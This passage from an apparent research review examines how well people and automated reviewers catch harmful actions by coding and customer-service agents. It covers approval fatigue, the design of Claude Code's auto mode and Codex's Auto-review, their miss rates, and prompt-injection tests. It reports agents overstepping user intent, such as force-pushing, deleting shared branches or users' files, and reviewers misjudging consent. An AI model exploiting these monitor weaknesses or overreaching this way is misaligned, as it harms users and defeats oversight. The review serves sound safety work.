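Developers who knew about the dangers were not more cautious either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions in ways the adjustment didn't capture, rather than because hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often, for six of the seven action types.

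Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits. People seldom understate their diligence, so the real shares of unread approvals are probably higher.

### Experiments under other conditions

People catch more when approval prompts are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action individually. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and wrongly refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

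Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain why the catch rate was more than four times as high. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, and the participants had no other work to do. They needed only about eight seconds per action, and the session was too short for them to tire much.

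Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not it did harm. About 88% of the group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 21% approved announcing the user's trip in a public post. Some of these approvals were presumably deliberate choices rather than lapses.

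For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who had faced all 18 prompts, so cutting the number of prompts nearly in half did not help, at least in a session this short.

More time doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked, and they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They were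 inspecting finished work, which is easier in some ways than judging a command before it runs.

They rarely failed for lack of activity. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test. The checks thinned out from there:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
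| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect in other ways. In one task, which concerned a member's bill, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Many participants asked the agent to "check" its own code or repeated a test that the code had already passed.

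Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had found the defect. Those who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Neither set of measurements reliably distinguished participants who found the defect from those who missed it.

Supervising an agent can also narrow what a person looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with the agent. The supervised agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 designs,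 equally often for four and less often for two. For preselected settings, avoidance rose from 33% when people worked alone to 80% when they supervised the agent.

This is encouraging, but Operator avoided some of the traps by itself, so the improvement reflects the agent's performance as well as the supervisor's and is not a catch rate. Each percentage also rests on only about 11 people. Supervisors often succeeded by ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without spotting the manipulation. They tended to look only where the agent was working. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones". When Operator stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before placing an order, supervisors almost always examined the action. But Operator asked rarely and at moments that obviously mattered, unlike a coding agent that asks dozens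 of times a day.

### Why people miss bad actions

Habituation probably explains the decline within a session. People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, and permission prompts look alike and are nearly always harmless. Habituation to approval requests is called approval fatigue. It is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% and with the interviewee who stopped caring, but it doesn't explain why many people approved a dangerous command early in a session, unless they had brought the habit from earlier work.

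Even a fresh reviewer can miss a bad action when bad actions are rare, since they may have no particular reason to expect one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented findings that people monitoring for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and the watch grows longer. The programming experiment offers limited evidence of how quickly expectations change. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but it would not be surprising if one success were enough to restore trust.

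Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. An approval prompt encourages errors of commission because the agent has already chosen the action and the reviewer sees it as a proposal to accept.

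The bias isn't always large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Unlike these experts, someone who approves tool calls usually hasn't formed their own view first, so they have less to compare the agent's proposal with.

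The effort of correcting a mistake adds to the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Permission prompts also make refusing more work than approving, since approving takes one keystroke and refusing usually means explaining what the agent should do instead.

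Reviewers can lose skill over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, the person has fewer chances to practise it, look for evidence or weigh alternatives, so their skill fades and they lose track of what is going on in the system. Yet the cases left for them are the rare and difficult ones, which demand the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

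Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they give no measurements of it in a working product. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever comes with a smooth and confident summary, training will favour such summaries, which make later reviews even harder.

The short-term part of their argument is well supported, but the evidence for lasting harm is thinner. It comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it comes from following the same reviewers of agents over months to see whether they catch fewer bad actions.

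In the programming experiment, participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But people who often delegated work to agents did no better or worse than people who seldom did. This suggests that heavy use does not quickly weaken the ability to oversee agents, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

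Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. That makes the job harder to learn, but not necessarily impossible. Participants in the programming experiment fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions turned out.

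### What might help

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies in six groups. They draw most from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and test none of them on agents. The strength of the evidence varies widely from group to group.

The best-supported method is strategic friction, which requires the reviewer to think before approving. At the kettle company, a clerk could read the complaint and enter a refund amount before seeing the agent's figure of $60. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. That research concerned advice on decisions, not tool calls, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such systems. The clerk would also repeat much of the agent's work, so the method makes sense only for a small number of important actions.

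Explanations are a less reliable aid. They can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for displaying the agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues also want designers to limit which actions need approval and to group related actions for review. Yan tested one version of such limits with a third group, whose 35 members set their own rules in advance. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who decided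 every action as it came up. When an "ask" rule applied to such an action, they approved it 67% of the time.

Writing the rules may have made people feel protected already, though the experiment can't confirm this. People who chose "never" also dropped out of the later prompts, leaving a more permissive group to answer them, and Yan recruited some of the participants who wrote rules after random assignment ended. Still, the experiment shows no sign that letting users write their own rules makes them safer. There is weaker evidence for showing people exactly what will change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved four of the seven action types without close review. However, careful people may simply be more inclined both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

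A third approach is to monitor the reviewers. A company can watch for review times that stay short as the agent's work grows more complex, or for refusals that become rarer. It can also plant seeded errors, which are harmless test cases that look like bad actions. Review time is an imperfect measure of how carefully people check. Participants in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of the extra time came from fixing the defect after they found it. Judging by the same experiment, reviewers' own confidence would be useless as a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people who know the measure will learn to satisfy it, perhaps by leaving a prompt open for longer without reading it.

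They recommend training on an agent's typical errors and regular practice at the underlying task without AI. The improvement from 28% to 51% suggests that telling people what they missed can help, but the participants may have become more suspicious rather than better at spotting bad actions. One said that failing a task made them think there might be a trap in the questions. General warnings look less useful, because the developers who knew about incidents still approved actions freely.

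Breaks, rotation and shifts are the remedies for fatigue, but the closest evidence, the decline within sessions in Anthropic's study, suggests they would have limited benefit. Even if a break restored people completely, they would catch only about 17% of dangerous commands, which is too few to rely on.

The last group concerns who does the reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers who know the subject, gain nothing from an approval and have no output targets that discourage careful reading. At the kettle company, this would rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on how many complaints they close in a day. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, similarly advises organisations to assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. The advice addresses the conditions that Anthropic's testers lacked.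 It may be the most important of all, but none of these experiments compares an independent expert with a user who approves their own agent's work.

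## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the 1,053-person study, far more than the testers did, but almost nobody should have approved those commands. Ordinary work is harder to judge, because a deletion that one user wanted can be a disaster for another. Users of two popular coding agents can now leave that judgment to a model. Claude Code added auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI's Codex added Auto-review in April 2026. Both work as confirmation gates, but they send most refusals back to the agent instead of to a person.

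### How auto mode decides

Most of a coding agent's tool calls read files, edit files or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. At launch, Anthropic described three ways for auto mode to handle a call:

- Calls that only read or search run at once, because their tools are on a built-in allowlist. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter.
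- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Programmers usually keep these files under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect an edit afterwards and reverse it.
- Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, since they would let almost any command skip the reviewer.

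The reviewer decides in one or two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. Calls that pass the filter go ahead. If the filter flags a call, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. The second stage is slower, but only flagged calls need it.

In an incident from Anthropic's own log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern. Under auto mode, listing the branches would need no review, but the deletion would go to the reviewer. Anthropic expects the reviewer to block it, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent could then delete the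 local branches instead, or ask the user.

Auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working, whereas at launch Claude Code ended the whole run.

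The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the results because a web page or file may contain text that an attacker planted. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on the company's test of overeager actions. But withholding them also deprives the reviewer of some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the reviewer can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

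Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model and added many rules about what to block. One rule is against deleting stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name. As written, it covers the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The reviewer should never approve these, even at the user's request, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

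### How Auto-review decides

In Codex, whether an action is reviewed depends first on where it takes place. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access and can typically work only in the current workspace. Actions within these limits run without review. The agent has to request approval to go beyond them, for example to reach a website or edit a file elsewhere. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

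This reviewing agent receives more information than auto mode's reviewer does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists its inputs as the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. The reviewing agent can also look things up, although it rarely does. It weighs the possible harm against the user's consent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that it can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has sufficiently authorised.

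If the reviewer denies a request, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, or 240 times as often.

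The sandbox spared the user far more decisions than the reviewing agent did, and its limits don't depend on a model's judgment. A command with no network access can't email anyone, even if the agent gives a convincing reason for doing so. But a sandbox suits programming better than customer service. The kettle company's agent exists to send emails and issue refunds, so nearly all its consequential actions would reach outside the sandbox and need review.

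### The published error rates

Both companies tested their reviewers before release. The miss rate in the table is the share of bad actions that a reviewer let through, or 100% minus its catch rate.

| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode at launch, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% false alarms |
| Auto mode at launch | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
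| Auto mode at launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% missed, down from 12% |
| Auto-review at launch, April 2026 | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review at launch | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed (90.3% caught) |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on these actions "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure in the table because the agent proposed them during real work. But there were only 52 such actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they include no harm that everybody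 overlooked.

Auto-review's higher catch rate (90.3%, against 83% for auto mode) doesn't show that it is the better reviewer, because OpenAI tested it on synthetic cases, which may be easier or harder than real ones. OpenAI used them because its own traffic contained too few dangerous cases. The false alarm rates aren't comparable either, because Auto-review's 0.9% covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Across all of Codex's actions, it denied 0.07%. The 0.9% also counts every denial of a user-approved request as a false alarm, and since users approve nearly everything, some of those denials may have been correct.

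Anthropic's August figures are newer, but they measure different things. The 89% is for clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. After Apollo shared successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. In that retest, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

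Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file is meant to take control of the agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, whereas Auto-review cut the success rate by about 70%. The result reflects the agents more than their reviewers, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The programmer Simon Willison, who accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, wanted more independent confirmation that no attacks succeeded against it.

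The August article reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. The article gives no new false alarm rate, but at the launch rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 acceptable calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

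Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them (0.1%) are bad. At auto mode's launch rates, the reviewer blocks about 8 of the 10 bad actions (10 × 0.83) and about 40 of the 9,990 acceptable ones (9,990 × 0.004). About five in six of the 48 blocked actions are therefore ones the user would have approved.

This happens because acceptable actions outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a reviewer with a high catch rate and a very low false alarm rate makes more wrong blocks than correct ones. The share of blocks that are correct is *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate of bad actions, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. If 1% of actions were bad, the same reviewer would catch 83 and wrongly block 40, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. Correct and wrong blocks would be equal in number at a base rate of about 0.5%.

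The calculation also shows why auto mode has a second stage. At launch, the fast filter on its own missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of real traffic. In the example, the filter would catch about 9 of the 10 bad actions but also stop about 850 acceptable ones. Adding the slower second stage would mean catching one fewer bad action but would remove about 810 of the false alarms.

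Even 40 false alarms would be a serious nuisance if each one stopped the work. Assuming false alarms are independent, 55% of sessions with 200 acceptable calls would have to wait for a person at least once. Most of these stops can be avoided by letting the agent retry. The agent receives notice of the block and tries something else, so the user loses a little time and may never notice. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way, and in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

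A bad action does far more harm than a retry, so it makes sense to accept several false alarms for each bad action caught. However, an agent with unlimited retries might eventually get a bad action approved. The limits on repeated blocks guard against this. They rarely affect ordinary work, because at a 0.4% false alarm rate it takes about 5,000 acceptable calls to collect 20 false alarms. Three in a row would be rarer still if false alarms were independent, but they tend to cluster. For example, a reviewer that hasn't been told that a server belongs to the company may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks this sort of information.

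A human reviewer could also look at only the 48 blocked calls, where about one in six is a bad action, instead of one in a thousand across all calls. That should make it easier to stay alert, but the reviewer would never see the two bad actions that got through.

### Do fewer harmful actions happen in practice?

Test sets can't show whether users are better protected, since that also depends on what the agent does after a block and how people use each setting. For a comparison from real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live company database would score 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source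 code would score 10.

Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and the way the sessions were selected could explain part of the gap. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. These counts are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. But the systems might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for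 example if a dangerous attempt triggers a flag even when the reviewer blocks it.

Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode did not become the default until August. People who worked on live systems may have followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual approval, which would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more time to do damage. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

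Under "manual approval", some actions ran without a person approving them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved any shell command, or anything run by a general-purpose tool such as Python. Auto mode ignores such rules. Some of the difference may therefore come from reviewing those commands at all, rather than from a model reviewing them better than an attentive person would.

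The grading adds more uncertainty because a model judged how explicitly the user had asked for an action, and these systems are known to misjudge consent. In a manual session, the user may also have clicked "approve" on the harmful action, so the count depends on whether the grader treated that click as a request.

Anthropic could settle the question only by randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm across all sessions, flagged or not. For now, the comparison is modest evidence that auto mode is no more dangerous than manual approval as people actually use it. This is consistent with the study of paid testers, which had a clearer design but an artificial task.

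There is less evidence about what happens without a reviewer. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. We would expect this pattern if the safeguards work, but we can't calculate deletion rates without knowing how many people used each setting.

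### Knowing what the user agreed to

When Anthropic examined the overeager actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewer treats the request as consent, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every version made the results worse overall.

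Unlike a user who approves their own agent's work, an automated reviewer has to infer consent from a few typed sentences. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files.

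The results are very different from the launch figures. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 acceptable ones. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 and blocked 12 of 116. Neither reviewer's block rate differed clearly between out-of-scope and acceptable actions, so on these tasks their decisions were a poor indication of what the user wanted.

Poor judgment is only part of the explanation. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of the agent's earlier calls. No reviewer could have known those rules, though a cautious one could have blocked the action because the request was vague. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to do this, but the reviewer still let more than half of the out-of-scope actions through.

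Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
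| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always make the same decision twice. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas adjusting a reviewer's caution usually reduces one and increases the other. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated. Real users would do less well, because the added sentences came from the answer key and left nothing out.

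A stronger reviewing model was no substitute. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intentions, but a stronger model did not make Codex's reviewer more accurate with the original requests. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 because the model refused to answer all 197 requests for a second judgment, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 acceptable actions from another test, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

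Some errors remained even when the limits were stated, partly because reviewers lacked information that Anthropic chooses to withhold. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the results of an earlier search. When Yang and colleagues ran a common procedure with nine models, reviewers without those results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% for reviewers with them. Withholding results protects the reviewer from planted text, so a developer has to decide whether planted text or missing information is the greater risk.

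Codex's remaining errors came more from how its reviewer weighs consent against risk. In one run, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. That policy may be sensible for a developer's temporary files, but it would be a poor one for the kettle company, where small refunds can add up.

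Outside researchers, including Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, have also found failures beyond those in the companies' published tests.

### What still needs a person

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It also advises users to check high-stakes production changes themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's Auto-review could be misled in the company's own tests, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

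The evidence also comes mostly from programming. Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps in October 2026, but it says the data it published in August are specifically for Claude Code. A company with a different kind of agent would need to test the reviewer on that agent's actions. Auto mode's reviewer also looks for consent in the user's messages, but the kettle company's agent gets its messages from customers, who have no authority over the company's money. The company would have to write its refund policy into the reviewer's instructions, which both products allow in some form, and also enforce the refund limit in the payment software.

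Users can also combine the two kinds of review. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule for a particular command, and the software will stop for a person's approval whenever it recognises that command, even in auto mode. A "deny" rule blocks the command. Auto mode's reviewer also treats a typed instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it keeps no separate record of the instruction, and Anthropic acknowledges that compaction can remove the message. Compaction could therefore have removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait from the reviewer's context as well as the agent's.

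## What does human review cost, and can more of it make things worse?

Reviewing an agent's action takes a person's time, interrupts their other work and keeps the agent waiting. Refusing an action that was fine also does some harm. Doubling the number of reviews doubles the time spent on them, but it can much more than double the wait and may make the reviewer worse at spotting bad actions.

### Reviewer time

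In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval led to 720 interruptions and Auto-review led to 3. Assuming each approval takes 30 seconds, that is six hours of a person's time compared with a minute and a half. At eight seconds each, roughly what participants in Yan's experiment needed, the 720 approvals would take 1.6 hours. Without the sandbox, a person approving all 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would need 83 hours. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use case and how the sandbox is set up.

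At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a 30-second review costs 25 cents. Automated checks are much cheaper. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated auditor over the records of a retailer's marketing agent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, shows a model what the command did and reverses the changes if the model rejects them.

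| Reviewer | Price per action | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Person (assumed values) | $0.25 | 30 seconds, plus any wait |
| Auditor from Cong and colleagues | $0.0028 | 0.43 seconds |
| Caper | $0.0013 | 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second for the trial run |

The auditor could check all 720 of OpenAI's actions for about $2, compared with $180 for a person. But automated review can cost more than the agent it supervises. Caper's approvals cost $0.0135 per task, about two and a half times as much as the inexpensive agent they supervised.

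The table also doesn't show how good the reviews are. The auditor worked through old records and never blocked a live agent. Its accuracy depended on how much it read. In tests designed so that the final action looked innocent, a checker that saw only that action caught 9% of the policy violations. The auditor, which also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals, caught 96%. A human reviewer has the same difficulty. A clerk can approve "send the campaign" in five seconds, but may need several minutes to discover that the draft contains internal prices. So thirty seconds is probably too low for the actions that most need checking.

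Measuring review in hours also understates the effort. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half the sample reported both.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, so the first would take about a third more reviewer time.

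### Waiting

The agent can wait much longer than the review takes. A clerk may need 30 seconds to approve a refund but be at lunch when the request arrives. The closest measurements come from code review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined accepted code changes that agents had proposed. Projects accepted 57.7% of them within six minutes, but changes that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of that gap has other causes, since harder changes probably attract more comments and some of the comments came from bots.

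Waits grow quickly as a reviewer approaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *m*

Here *m* is the average time per review, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, and *v* measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). With 30-second reviews and *v* = 1, the formula gives:

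| Requests per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Going from 108 to 114 requests an hour more than doubles the wait, and at 120 the queue grows without limit. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the reviewer does nothing else. Real waits are likely to be longer, because requests come in bursts and reviewers have other duties.

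How much a wait matters depends on what else the agent can do in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, getting an answer and each period that a task stays unfinished. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it works. In their simulations, coordinating the requests of three or four agents cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model covers requests for missing information, which an agent can sometimes find for itself, but the point about timing also applies to approval, which it can't give itself. The kettle company's agent could request approval for a refund first and draft the email while it waits.

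### Interrupted attention

A quick approval can also cause mistakes in the reviewer's other work. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeat seven steps in a fixed order and occasionally interrupted them to have them type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students went on to the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The students were no worse at performing the individual steps, so the errors came from losing their place in the sequence rather than from losing concentration.

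Approving a prompt can easily take that long. A prompt about the task at hand may be less disruptive than typing unrelated characters, but many users do something else while an agent works.

People partly adapt to interruptions. In a similar experiment, *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) found that the people interrupted most often resumed faster and more accurately than those interrupted least often. However, they were slower on uninterrupted tasks, apparently because they were prepared for an interruption that never came. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes something similar in people waiting for agents. They kept part of their attention on the agent even while doing other work, because it might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. If so, reducing 720 prompts to 3 removes nearly all of the approval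 time but not all of the distraction, since the user still doesn't know when the three will come.

### Wrongly blocked actions

Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions that their tasks required. Suppose the kettle company's clerks review 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad, and they refuse good actions at the same rate and catch 60% of the bad ones. They will stop 6 bad actions and about 59 good ones. After each wrong refusal, a customer has to write again or the agent has to find another way to do the task.

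Better information can reduce wrong refusals without letting more harmful actions through. Caper's developers tested it on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command ran a destructive tool in one task and a harmless one in the other. When the approving model saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 50% to 83% of the harmless versions, depending on how the tool was packaged. When it also saw what the command had done in the sandbox, it blocked at most 4% of them, and fewer destructive commands got through.

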